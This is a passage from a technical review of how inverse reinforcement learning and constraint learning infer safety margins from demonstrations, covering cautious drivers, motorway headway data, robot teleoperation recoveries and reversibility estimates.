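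Yue and colleagues proved that a strict constraint will keep working for any states and actions that are forbidden in both environments. It needs more data, however, and their bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor is 0.9. They tested both methods in four gridworlds, doubling the chance of a random move from 5 to 10 per cent and raising the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15. The penalty method learned faster in the original worlds but led to unsafe routes in the new ones. The constraints kept the machine safe, and it collected about as much reward as an expert. This was a hard test for penalties, because the reward for reaching the goal rose by up to 15 times.

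Transferring a ban is right if the expert would never enter the state, whatever the reward. But the expert's choice in the example shows only that avoiding the state is worth at least 1. If avoiding it is worth 1.5, the expert would take the direct route in the new environment, where that route earns 2 more than the detour. The penalty would then reproduce the expert's preference, and the ban would be too strict.

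### Necessity or caution

A driver with 4 m/s² brakes always starts braking at least 60 metres from the wall when travelling at 20 m/s. At that speed, the states between 50 and 60 metres are recoverable, but they never appear in the log. Their scores are also infinite, so the method returns a zone 60 metres deep. This is an inference from the theorem, which assumes an expert who uses all the safe space. Qadri and colleagues did not test it with deliberately cautious experts. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) similarly conclude that the constraint their own method learns will include safe states if the expert departs from the standard route when safety doesn't require it.

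The driver could have several reasons for starting at 60 metres. They would all lead to the same behaviour in this car at this speed, but not in another car or at another speed.

| Reason for starting at 60 m | Same car at 10 m/s | Car with 8 m/s² brakes at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Likes to stop 10 m short of the wall | 22.5 m | 35 m |
| Has to stop 10 m short because of a ditch the analyst hasn't noticed | 22.5 m | 35 m |
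| Expects the brakes to deliver only five-sixths of their rated force | 15 m | 30 m |
| Brakes gently in any car, for the passengers' comfort | 15 m | 60 m |

The 60-metre zone predicts the original behaviour perfectly whatever the driver's reason, but it predicts behaviour in the other car correctly only if the reason is comfort. An analyst could recognise a concern for comfort or a distrust of the brakes by watching the driver at both speeds and in both cars. No amount of driving would show whether the driver likes space or is avoiding a ditch, so someone would have to look at the ground.

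Even if there is no ditch, the 10 metres could reflect an instrumental or an intrinsic taste. To tell which, the analyst would need to check whether the gap shrinks when the driver knows the road is dry. In a simulation, a researcher can at least compute the tube and subtract it from the learned zone. Analysts who fit constraints to real traffic or hospital records seldom know the dynamics well enough to do that.

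### Learning from safe data alone

Researchers have tried to make learned constraints less conservative without asking anyone to demonstrate failures. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) treats demonstrated states as safe and the learner's other states as an unlabelled mixture of safe and unsafe ones. *ILCL* (2025) uses the game between learner and classifier to search for rules in temporal logic, which can describe the order of events. Temporal logic could express a rule such as "do not pass the point of safe return before checking the weather" even if no single position is forbidden.

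Yang and Sibai turn the learned constraint into a control barrier function. This is a function B that is positive in safe states, with the guarantee that some action always satisfies

dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0.

A safety filter lets the machine's ordinary controller act while this condition holds, and otherwise makes the smallest correction that restores it. For the car with 4 m/s² brakes, B could be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. If α simply multiplies B by 1 per second, the filter does not intervene at 20 m/s until the car is 70 metres from the wall. At 60 metres it requires braking of at least 2 m/s², and at 50 metres it requires full braking. The engineer's choice of α therefore adds a margin beyond the stopping distance, which an analyst studying a log from this car might mistake for a preference.

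Yang and Sibai compared filters trained on labels from the learned constraint with filters trained on true labels. The table gives collisions and successful runs as percentages.

| Simulated machine | Learned labels: collisions | Learned labels: successes | True labels: collisions | True labels: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0 | 80.6 | 0 | 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.6 | 99.4 |
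| Car | 1.8 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 | 77.2 | 1.5 | 98.0 |

These results use a shortcut that speeds up training. Without it, the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9.3 per cent. An earlier method, which treats the edge of the region the expert visited as unsafe, also prevented every collision by the first robot, but the robot reached its goal in only 9.8 per cent of runs.

The experts in these tests were controllers, and most left the standard route only when a safety filter required it, so the tests don't show how the method would handle a cautious person. The first robot's expert had mostly driven close to the obstacle, and the learned constraint also forbade open ground further away. The results also depend heavily on the score above which the engineer counts a state as unsafe, which Yang and Sibai set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the machine. A lower threshold forbids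 more states, so the engineer partly decides the size of the learned margin. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) learns a barrier function from even less information, without a record of the expert's actions or labels for safe and unsafe states.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, present an algorithm that learns how to act without trying to recover the constraint. They argue that methods which judge whole trajectories can reject one for a single unfamiliar step, so a machine that has strayed gains nothing by returning to safety. Their algorithm judges each step separately, giving the machine the task reward in states that resemble the expert's and a penalty elsewhere. It also tries to keep the value of actions in unfamiliar states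 below the value of the expert's action in the nearest familiar state. This gives the machine an instrumental reason to recover, even if the log contains no recoveries. But if it learned from the driver who starts braking at 60 metres, it would also treat the space between 50 and 60 metres as a place to leave.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate their own examples of unsafe behaviour. Their method learns from the demonstrations how the machine moves, then simulates small changes to the expert's actions. If a change would have earned more reward, the method labels it unsafe, on the assumption that the expert avoided it because it was forbidden. Zhang and colleagues prove that these labels are correct if the expert's behaviour is the best possible under the true constraint, though they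 don't expect this condition to hold exactly. The cautious driver doesn't meet the condition if the reward counts only travel time. Starting to brake at 59 metres would save a little time, so the method would label it unsafe.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the area shared by the learned and true unsafe regions as a fraction of the area covered by either. Their method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for an earlier method that also trained on possibly unsafe behaviour. Because they counted the highest-scoring 15 per cent of the map as unsafe for every method, the comparison tests whether a method puts the unsafe region in the right place, but not whether it makes the region too large. On five simulated robots, their method led to 34.6 to 96.8 per cent fewer violations than the earlier one, though sometimes with lower reward.

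Another test by Zhang and colleagues bears more directly on excess caution. They gave a version of their method the form of the constraint, a limit on how far back a robot could go, and used it to estimate the limit from one demonstration. The true limit was −3. The estimate was −2.98 for a simulated two-legged runner but −2.05 for a four-legged robot, which would forbid almost a full unit of permitted ground. They link this error to a demonstration that was further from optimal. A cautious expert would be expected to produce an error in this direction, but one can't tell from a single demonstration whether caution caused it.

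## Highway driving: the gaps drivers keep

Motorway traffic supplies far more demonstrations than a laboratory can, and researchers can measure the safety margin in each one. They usually measure time headway, which is the distance between the fronts of two vehicles divided by the speed of the one behind. At 30 m/s, a headway of two seconds is 60 metres. If both drivers can brake equally hard and the following driver takes a second to react, the following driver needs about 30 metres plus the length of the car in front to avoid a collision. The remaining distance is safety margin, which gives the following driver time to see what the car in front does before responding.

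Much of the research uses highD, a set of drone recordings from motorways near Cologne. It contains 110,500 vehicles, with positions accurate to 10 centimetres (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *The impact of the following vehicles' behaviors on the car-following behaviors*). But the recordings cover only 420 metres of road, which a car at 30 m/s crosses in 14 seconds. An analyst can compare thousands of drivers but can't follow one driver through changing conditions, which would be necessary to separate an instrumental taste for space from an intrinsic one.

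### Three ways to model a gap

A model can include the gap as a feature of its reward, measured as distance or headway. The modelled driver will then give up some of the gap for a large enough gain in speed. Engineers also write such terms by hand. For example, *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) uses a log-normal curve that gives the highest reward near one preferred distance and less on either side.

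If the gap is a constraint, no gain in speed justifies letting it fall below the limit. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) sets such a limit by applying a cost whenever headway falls below a set threshold.

A model can also assume that the driver keeps the gap because the car in front might brake, not because the gap is itself a goal. The size of the gap then depends on how likely the driver thinks braking is and how much weight the driver gives to bad outcomes. All three models can explain a two-second headway, but their predictions differ when conditions change.

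| Explanation of the two-second headway | If the driver is late | If the car in front is certain to hold its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature: the driver likes the space | Shorter | Two seconds |
| Constraint: the driver never goes closer | Two seconds | Two seconds |
| Attitude to risk: the car in front may brake | Shorter | Shorter |

Only the explanation based on risk describes an instrumental taste for open options.

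### Limits chosen by researchers

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) used highD to test whether inverse constraint learning could recover limits on speed and distance. The researchers cut the recordings into 3,041 scenarios. In each, a program drove one car while the surrounding traffic followed its recorded paths. The car had to reach its destination in time without hitting anything or leaving the road.

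Nobody knows what limits real drivers observe, so Liu, Luo and colleagues set their own, a maximum speed of 40 m/s and a minimum distance of 20 metres. They trained an artificial expert, penalising it for breaking these limits, and used its trips as demonstrations. The human drivers supplied only the surrounding traffic and the starting conditions. This is easy to miss because later work, such as *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the data for the same task as human trajectories.

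Twenty metres is also a poor guide to the gap a careful driver would keep. At 30 m/s, roughly the average speed in highD, a car covers that distance in two-thirds of a second, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues note that German drivers face fines for headways below 0.9 seconds. Liu, Luo and colleagues also tried 40 metres and 60 metres, which at that speed is the commonly advised two-second gap, but the artificial expert often drove off the road to keep its distance. Liu, Luo and colleagues rejected lower speed limits because many cars were already going faster when their scenario began.

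The table shows how cars behaved under the constraints that four methods learned. The reward counts only trips that broke no limit.

| Method | Trips over the speed limit | Reward | Trips under the distance limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty added to the reward | 14% | −19.3 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Classifier | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Maximum-entropy constraint | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
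| Distribution over constraints | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

The penalty method broke the limits least often, but its cars left the road much more often than those of the other methods. Liu, Luo and colleagues' method, which learns a distribution over constraints, earned the most reward under the distance limit but still broke it on nearly a third of trips. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports better results with a newer method, and also points out that the limits were arbitrary and that even an expert trained on them could not avoid breaking them.

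These scores measure the car's behaviour, not whether the learned limit is close to 20 metres. Liu, Luo and colleagues could compare the learned and true constraints directly on small gridworlds. There, most methods matched the expert's behaviour well but learned a noticeably different constraint, usually one that was too strict, even though they were given the reward.

### What real gaps depend on

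Liu, Zhang and colleagues fitted rewards to the human drivers in highD to find out whether a car close behind affects the gap a driver keeps in front. They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a simulated driver alongside a classifier trained to distinguish its driving from human driving, and extracts a reward from the classifier. They also matched 81 pairs of episodes in which the car in front changed speed in similar ways. Drivers with another car at most one second behind them kept an average headway of 2.48 seconds, compared with 3.67 seconds for drivers with at least three seconds behind them clear. A single episode with a headway of almost 28 seconds accounts for about 0.3 seconds of this difference.

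The rewards for the two groups also differed, with more reward for closing in on the car in front when another car was close behind. But the reward depended only on the driver's own speed and the distance and relative speed of the car in front. Because the state left out the car behind, a driver's response to pressure from behind looked like a change in what the driver wanted. The comparison is also observational, and drivers in dense traffic tend to have less space both in front and behind, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with tailgating.

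*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) found a similar problem in a driving simulator. As the share of automated trucks rose, the time people spent at short gaps fell from 28.5 to 18.1 per cent of their following time. This happened because they were behind trucks more often and kept further back from trucks than from cars, not because they had changed how they followed. An analyst whose records left out the type of vehicle in front could have wrongly concluded that people had become more cautious. The headway people aimed for also varied more between one person's episodes than between people, so a single preferred gap for each driver would be a poor model.

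### Following an erratic driver

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended earlier work led by Anirudha Majumdar with an experiment in which the researchers set both the goal and the risks. Ten people in a driving simulator tried to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car had a 30 per cent chance each of carrying on, accelerating or braking, and a 10 per cent chance of changing lanes. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After about a minute of practice, each person drove for a minute to train the model and another minute to test it.

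The standard model assumes that drivers minimise their average cost under the true probabilities. Singh and colleagues instead assume that they minimise

ρ(Z) = max E_q[Z], over all q in a set P,

where Z is the uncertain cost of a plan and each q assigns probabilities to the leader's manoeuvres. The driver judges every plan by its worst average over P. If P contains only the true probabilities, the result is the standard model. The method uses the maximum-entropy choice rule and infers P together with the weights on features such as distance and relative speed.

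Suppose that moving closer gives the driver a benefit of 1, but a loss of 2 if the leader brakes. The true probability of braking is 0.3, so the average loss is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. This is less than the benefit, so it is worth moving closer. For the most cautious participant whom Singh and colleagues describe in detail, P included probabilities of braking from about 0.5 to 0.85. The largest average loss is then 0.85 × 2 = 1.7, which is more than the benefit, so the driver stays back. This participant kept about six car lengths from the leader on average, while another, whom the model classed as risk-neutral, kept about three.

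The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better than the standard model for all ten participants. It reduced the error by 2.6 to 22.0 per cent, or about 11 per cent on average, with the largest gains for cautious drivers. It did worse at a few moments when the cars were far apart, for instance by predicting too early that the most cautious participant would brake, which Singh and colleagues attribute partly to overfitting. At one moment when the cars were close, it correctly assigned braking a probability of about 89 per cent, while the standard model assigned a higher probability to moving closer.

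As with Zurcher's breakdowns, it is hard to tell whether the cautious participant thought the leader was likely to brake or considered a near miss especially bad. With the true probabilities and a near-miss cost of 5.7 instead of 2, the driver would also stay back, since 0.3 × 5.7 is about 1.7. The method can separate these explanations only through the shapes of the cost curves, which Singh and colleagues fixed in advance. Because participants had to guess the probabilities, P may also partly describe a mistaken belief and not a dislike of risk. Another participant's result is harder to interpret, because the inferred P gave braking a very low probability, yet this person often braked early to keep a safe distance. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the person's uncertainty about whether the leader would accelerate, but someone who hardly expected the leader to slow down would have little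 reason to brake as a precaution.

A short gap could also mean that a driver isn't looking far ahead. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modelled 47 people overtaking traffic in a driving game and let the planning horizon vary with the situation, between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds. In traffic scenarios held back from training, the model's most likely action matched the person's 71.8 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for standard AIRL. But Kim, Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of reward and planning can produce the same behaviour. An analyst who assumes too long a horizon could mistake short-sightedness for a willingness to take risks.

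### How people want to be driven

All these methods treat how people drive as evidence of what they want. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 15 people. Each person drove a simulated route and, in a later session, rode as a passenger through some of the same situations in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. Basu and colleagues changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that people would not recognise their own driving. The researchers scored how defensive each style was, using measures such as headway, distance during lane changes and speed in turns.

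On average, people preferred a more defensive driving style than their own. The p-value was 0.012, but the evidence is probably weaker than that because the test treated each person's ratings on different tasks as separate observations. Depending on the task, 80 to 93 per cent of people preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 per cent were wrong about which style that was.

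An engineer who copied these people's driving would therefore have given many of them a smaller margin than they wanted as passengers. But the difference was significant in only two of the four tasks, a lane change with a fast car approaching and a left turn at a traffic light. In a task where the car in front slowed down, people's own driving was on average more defensive than the style they preferred. One person who didn't know they were watching their own driving thought it left too much room. People had only four styles to choose from, so the study can't show how large a margin they would ideally have wanted.

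One reply is that drivers and passengers face different situations. A driver knows what they are about to do and can brake at any moment. A passenger has neither advantage, so someone with the same preferences could reasonably want more space as a passenger. Basu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, an article from Florida Atlantic University, describes a later study that also fits this explanation. People who trusted automated driving showed no significant difference between how aggressively they drove and how aggressively they wanted the car to drive.

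If the reply is right, a driver's log can accurately record what that person wants at the wheel and still be a poor guide to what they want as a passenger. But that wouldn't explain why so many people failed to recognise their own driving. Some may follow more closely than they realise, and maximum-entropy IRL would treat this consistent habit as a preference. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving passengers a working brake pedal. If people want more space because they lack control, the pedal should reduce the difference between the gaps they keep as drivers and the gaps they want as passengers. Bıyık's comparison methods, which he tried in driving simulations among other settings, could measure passengers' preferences directly if people judge each drive as passengers.

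### When other drivers respond

A gap also gives other drivers the option of moving into it. Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, used highD to model drivers who might cut into a gap of between 1 and 4.5 seconds in the next lane. Song treated this as a game in which one driver decides whether to cut in and the other whether to yield, and inferred the rewards from the recordings. The best models were right more than 75 per cent of the time, but this overstates their accuracy on cut-ins because most drivers stay in their lane. At most 51 per cent of the cut-ins they predicted took place, and they predicted at most 49 per cent of the cut-ins that took place. For an earlier model with rewards based on physics, only 4.4 per cent of predicted cut-ins took place.

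Gaps learned from human traffic may also work differently for an automated car. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely near an automated car, taking advantage of its defensive driving. A larger margin might therefore attract more cut-ins. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested the automated driving system Autoware.Universe, which followed another vehicle in 120 runs without a collision. Its minimum headway while cruising was between 5.5 and 9.4 seconds, well above the study's upper limit of 2.2 seconds for normal headway. At 30 m/s, even 5.5 seconds is 165 metres. On a busy motorway, other cars would keep moving into a gap that size, and the automated car would have to keep slowing to restore it.

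## Robot teleoperation: recovering from mistakes

Recordings of skilled robot operators contain few emergencies, much as recordings of drivers who keep a long headway contain little hard braking. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot remotely, often with hand controllers, and engineers use the recording to train a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1 per cent of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. Only 3.68 per cent of the episodes contained a recovery, in which the robot returns to an earlier, familiar kind of state, while 16.58 per cent contained a correction, which pushes the task forward from a bad state.

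Because of this scarcity, the analyst can't see operators' taste for recovery, and a robot that copies the log has no examples of what to do when something goes wrong. Robotics researchers have worked mainly on the second problem.

### How small errors build up

The simplest way to use a log is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tried it on two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated laps of a track that floats in space. Training on more laps did not make the policy fall off less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to get back to the middle. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before each obstacle. The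 policy often ended up pressed against an obstacle, and the log had no examples of how to get unstuck because the expert had never been in that position.

Let T be the number of steps in the task, and ε the probability that the copy chooses a wrong action in the states the expert visits. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, the copy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The excess can grow with the square of T because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can lead to a penalty at every later step.

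Suppose ε is 0.001 and the copy gets every step wrong after its first mistake. On average it will make about 4.9 mistakes in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of mistakes. If the copy instead recovered after five wrong steps each time, the totals would be about 0.5 and 1.0.

With Gordon, Ross and Bagnell developed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The researchers train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations and let it run. The expert then labels each state the policy reached with the action they would have taken there. The researchers add these labels to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the policies also learned to get unstuck.

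With DAgger, the extra cost grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small if the expert can recover within a few steps, for example by picking up a dropped towel. If the mistake can't be undone, as when the robot drops a glass and it breaks, u can be as large as T, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than the original one.

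Later work shows that errors can grow more slowly or more quickly than quadratically with task length. Foster and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a different measure of error during training can remove this growth when a policy chooses from a fixed list of actions. Robots usually choose continuous quantities such as joint angles, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with task length, even if the expert and the copy both follow simple policies. More complex policies or sufficiently spread-out expert data can reduce the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) pursues both approaches by having the policy commit to short sequences of actions and by collecting more varied demonstrations.

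### Adding noise to the controls

DAgger requires engineers to let a half-trained robot make mistakes, which can be dangerous, and people find labelling its states tedious. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) instead adds random noise to a person's commands while they demonstrate the task, so the robot drifts slightly off course and the person has to bring it back. The method sets the noise to resemble the errors the trained robot is likely to make.

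Their theory limits how much the copy's error can differ between the demonstrations and its own runs. The limit is

T · √(½ · D),

where D measures how different the two sets of trajectories are. Without noise, D is infinite as soon as the robot does something the expert never would. Noise gives every action some probability, which makes D finite. This is a weaker result than DAgger's, because it doesn't prove that the total cost grows in proportion to task length.

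Laskey and colleagues tested the method with four people, who taught a robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Each policy trained on 40 demonstrations. Policies trained with noise in 30 of them succeeded 79 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for those trained without noise. Doubling the noise setting lowered the success rate to 72 per cent, perhaps because it made the controls too hard to use.

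The theory also assumes that noise doesn't change what the person is trying to do, but Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for human supervisors. Someone with an instrumental taste for space has good reason to stay further from fragile objects when the controls are unreliable. That would complicate the training, but it would help an analyst work out why operators keep a margin, because a margin that grows with the noise is at least partly a response to risk. Laskey and colleagues measured the robots' performance but didn't measure how far the operators stayed from the bottles and boxes.

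### Teaching robots to back up

In HG-DAgger, a common variant of DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble. Hu and colleagues added two rules. The operator must return the robot to a familiar state before completing the current part of the task, and the episode ends as soon as that part is complete.

Backing up can undo progress, but it is often easier to learn than the task itself. For example, there are many acceptable places to hold a hanger before inserting it into a shirt, but only a few ways to insert it correctly. A robot that can back up can also try again. Suppose a task has five parts and each attempt at a part succeeds with probability 0.6. If failed attempts do no lasting damage, the robot will finish the whole task 8 per cent of the time with one attempt at each part, and 72 per cent with up to three.

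Hu and colleagues used a two-armed robot to hang shirts, seal a container with a snap-on lid, and pack a burger into a takeaway box. They also included an assembly task in simulation. They compared their shirt-hanging result with two earlier systems that learned from full demonstrations.

| Training data for hanging a shirt | Amount | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, recoveries and corrections (RaC) | 5 hours | 78.3% |
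| Full demonstrations (ALOHA Unleashed) | about 89 hours | 75.0% |
| Full demonstrations, plus images and text (GR-3) | 116 hours | about 64% |

The robots and set-ups differed, and Hu and colleagues had to estimate the 89 hours and the 64 per cent. Their own figure comes from 60 trials, so the difference between 78.3 and 75 per cent could easily be chance, but the saving in data is much harder to explain by chance. On their own robot, their method needed at most half as much data as training on full demonstrations to hang shirts equally well, and it consistently did better than HG-DAgger.

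Recoveries may not explain all of the advantage over HG-DAgger, since ending the episode early improved results in simulation even without the rule about backing up. Hu and colleagues also found that success rose almost linearly with the number of recoveries in successful runs, but the policies that recovered more often came from later rounds of training and had seen more data of every kind.

The robot received no reward in this method but imitated its operators, who were following instructions. A coloured map on their screen showed them where the robot's grippers should return. An analyst who applied inverse reinforcement learning to these recordings might infer that operators prefer to return to familiar places, when in fact the researchers had told them to.

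The recordings made without the backing-up rule are better evidence of what operators do by choice. In simulation, the ratio of recovery to correction was between 1:1 and 1:2 with the rule, but between 1:3 and 1:10 without it, so operators mostly pressed on when they were free to choose. They may still have cared about keeping options open but had less need to go back than the robot does, because a skilled person can often finish a task from an awkward position. A robot that had exactly their preferences might still need to act more cautiously than they do, because it is less able to get out of trouble.

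### A reward for finishing

The company Physical Intelligence combines human corrections with a reward. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The robot's reward was −1 for every step, 0 for finishing successfully and a large negative number for failing. The reward had no term for reversibility or safety margins.

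A separate network learned to predict the total future reward from the camera images and the instruction. The researchers labelled an action positive if it raised the predicted reward by enough, and negative otherwise. The policy learned from both kinds of action, and the researchers then ran it with the label set to positive. They labelled every human correction positive regardless of the prediction, because they assumed that experts always correct well.

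On the varied laundry and espresso tasks, training on the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version trained only on demonstrations. Success rates were above 90 per cent on every task except varied laundry. For the box task, the researchers ran two rounds of data collection, each with 600 attempts without human help and 360 with corrections. The final policy folded and labelled about 90 per cent of boxes within the ten-minute limit.

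These results don't show how much the corrections contributed, because Amin and colleagues did not compare the same task with and without them, and the robot also improved when it practised without corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, its success rate passed 90 per cent after one round of practice without corrections, and after two rounds it completed 50 per cent more items per hour. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position from which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

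A reward like this can produce an instrumental taste for open options. Suppose a quick way of folding a box takes 100 steps and fails 10 per cent of the time, while a more careful way takes 120 steps and fails 2 per cent of the time because the robot can undo a bad fold. The careful way takes 20 more steps but lowers the chance of failure by 8 percentage points, so it is better if the penalty for failure exceeds the penalty for 250 steps. The engineers therefore decide how much caution is worthwhile when they choose the failure penalty. Amin and colleagues chose theirs to ensure that failed attempts received low values, not to match how much operators dislike failure.

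### Choosing a path that can be undone

A robot can learn to recover from mistakes without learning to prefer paths that allow recovery. It might be very good at picking up whatever lands on the table, yet reach across the table's edge as readily as across the middle. To test for the preference, researchers would need to offer two routes that work equally well when nothing goes wrong, only one of which allows recovery from a mistake. The tests of DAgger, DART, RaC and π*0.6 measured whether the learner completed its task, and none isolated the choice between such routes.

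The Options gridworld tested whether an agent would avoid pushing a crate into a corner, but its designers set the penalty for lost options. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, ran similar tests but based the penalty on reversibility, which a computer estimated from recorded trajectories. Their agents were also simulated, and no human operators took part.

The estimate of reversibility relies on the order of events. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a glass and a rubber ball that fall from a table. The glass is always on the table before it is on the floor, but the ball can be in either place first because it bounces back. Grinsztajn and colleagues take pairs of observations from the same trajectory, shuffle them and train a network to predict which came first. They treat a change as irreversible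 if the network predicts the order with near certainty, and as reversible if its prediction is close to 50 per cent. The method needs no preference labels, because the recording already contains the correct order.

To score action a in state s, they take the states s′ that can follow and estimate

average over s′ of the probability that s comes after s′, when both appear in a trajectory.

This score is provably at least half the probability of returning to s under the behaviour in the log, so a score of 0.05 means that the chance of returning was at most 10 per cent. But an agent may fail to return because it can't or because it doesn't want to. If someone puts cups on a shelf and never takes them down, shelving a cup will look irreversible.

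Randomness helps distinguish these cases. If the agent takes each available action at least 10 per cent of the time, a score below 0.1³/2 = 0.0005 rules out any way of returning within three steps. Ruling out longer ways back would take a far lower score. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore rely on agents that keep changing during training and have an incentive to vary their actions. Expert operators are much more consistent, so their logs are poorly suited to the method. Recordings with deliberate recoveries should suit it better, since they show the robot moving in both directions.

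### A penalty and a filter

Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimates in two ways. One method subtracts a penalty from the reward when a step looks irreversible. The other rejects any action whose reversibility score is too low and makes the agent choose again.

In a small world called Turf, an agent could reach its goal along a stone path or by a shorter route over grass, which turned brown permanently where the agent walked. The grass did not affect the task reward. An agent trained with PPO on the task reward alone walked over the grass, while one trained with the penalty kept to the path. An agent with the filter damaged no grass even during training, though it learned the task more slowly.

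The penalty also helped in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. An agent trained with the penalty consistently solved all 1,000 levels in the test and did better than the same agent without it. Only about 1 per cent of actions in Sokoban are irreversible, but Ferret estimates that about half the levels require at least one. The agent must therefore have made irreversible moves when needed, whereas a strict filter could have made those levels impossible.

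The filter worked best in a version of Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, that lasted up to 50,000 steps. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained the estimator on recordings of an agent that acted at random and usually dropped the pole after about 20 steps. When they applied the filter to another random agent with a suitable threshold, that agent kept the pole up for the full 50,000 steps. Two standard learning algorithms managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

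Results like these depend on the settings. *Learning to Undo* (2025) argues that the method can miss slow reversals because it compares only events within a fixed window of time, and that a single threshold suits some situations better than others. One box in Ferret's Sokoban examples looks stuck against a wall, but the player can return it to its starting position in 17 actions. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a reversibility classifier for a different purpose, checking whether an agent is already in an irreversible state and may need a person to step in.

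### From reversibility to preference

The random agent in Cartpole had no preferences, yet its recordings were enough to estimate which actions were reversible. Such an estimate describes the environment and the habits of whoever made the recordings, but it isn't evidence that an operator values reversibility.

An analyst could look for that evidence by giving the estimate a weight in inverse reinforcement learning, as with the number of reachable states in the vase room. The estimate should come from separate recordings, preferably ones with plenty of random variation. If it came from the operators' own log, their habits would affect both the estimate and the choices it was meant to explain. In the cup example, the analyst would conclude that the operator kept choosing an irreversible action, when the operator just had no reason to take the cups down again.

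Even an accurate measure of how much weight operators give to keeping options open would not explain why they do so. Suppose operators carry a glass by remote control, either straight across a gap between two tables or by a longer route over a padded surface. The analyst could vary the noise in the controls, as in DART, and tell the operators how much to expect. If they took the longer route only when the controls were noisy, their preference for being able to recover would be instrumental. If they still took it when the controls were perfectly reliable, they might value being able to recover for its own sake, or they might not believe what they were told.

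## A delivery game: what people's comparisons reveal

Operators may never have to choose between two routes that differ only in whether they allow recovery from a mistake, but researchers can show people such a pair and ask which they prefer. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people to compare short clips from a delivery game to learn whether people judge a clip only by what happens in it or also by the position in which it ends. This matters for option value because the options a clip leaves open come after it ends.

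### The game

A van moves one square at a time around a ten-by-ten map. Each move subtracts 1 on white road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either ends the game.

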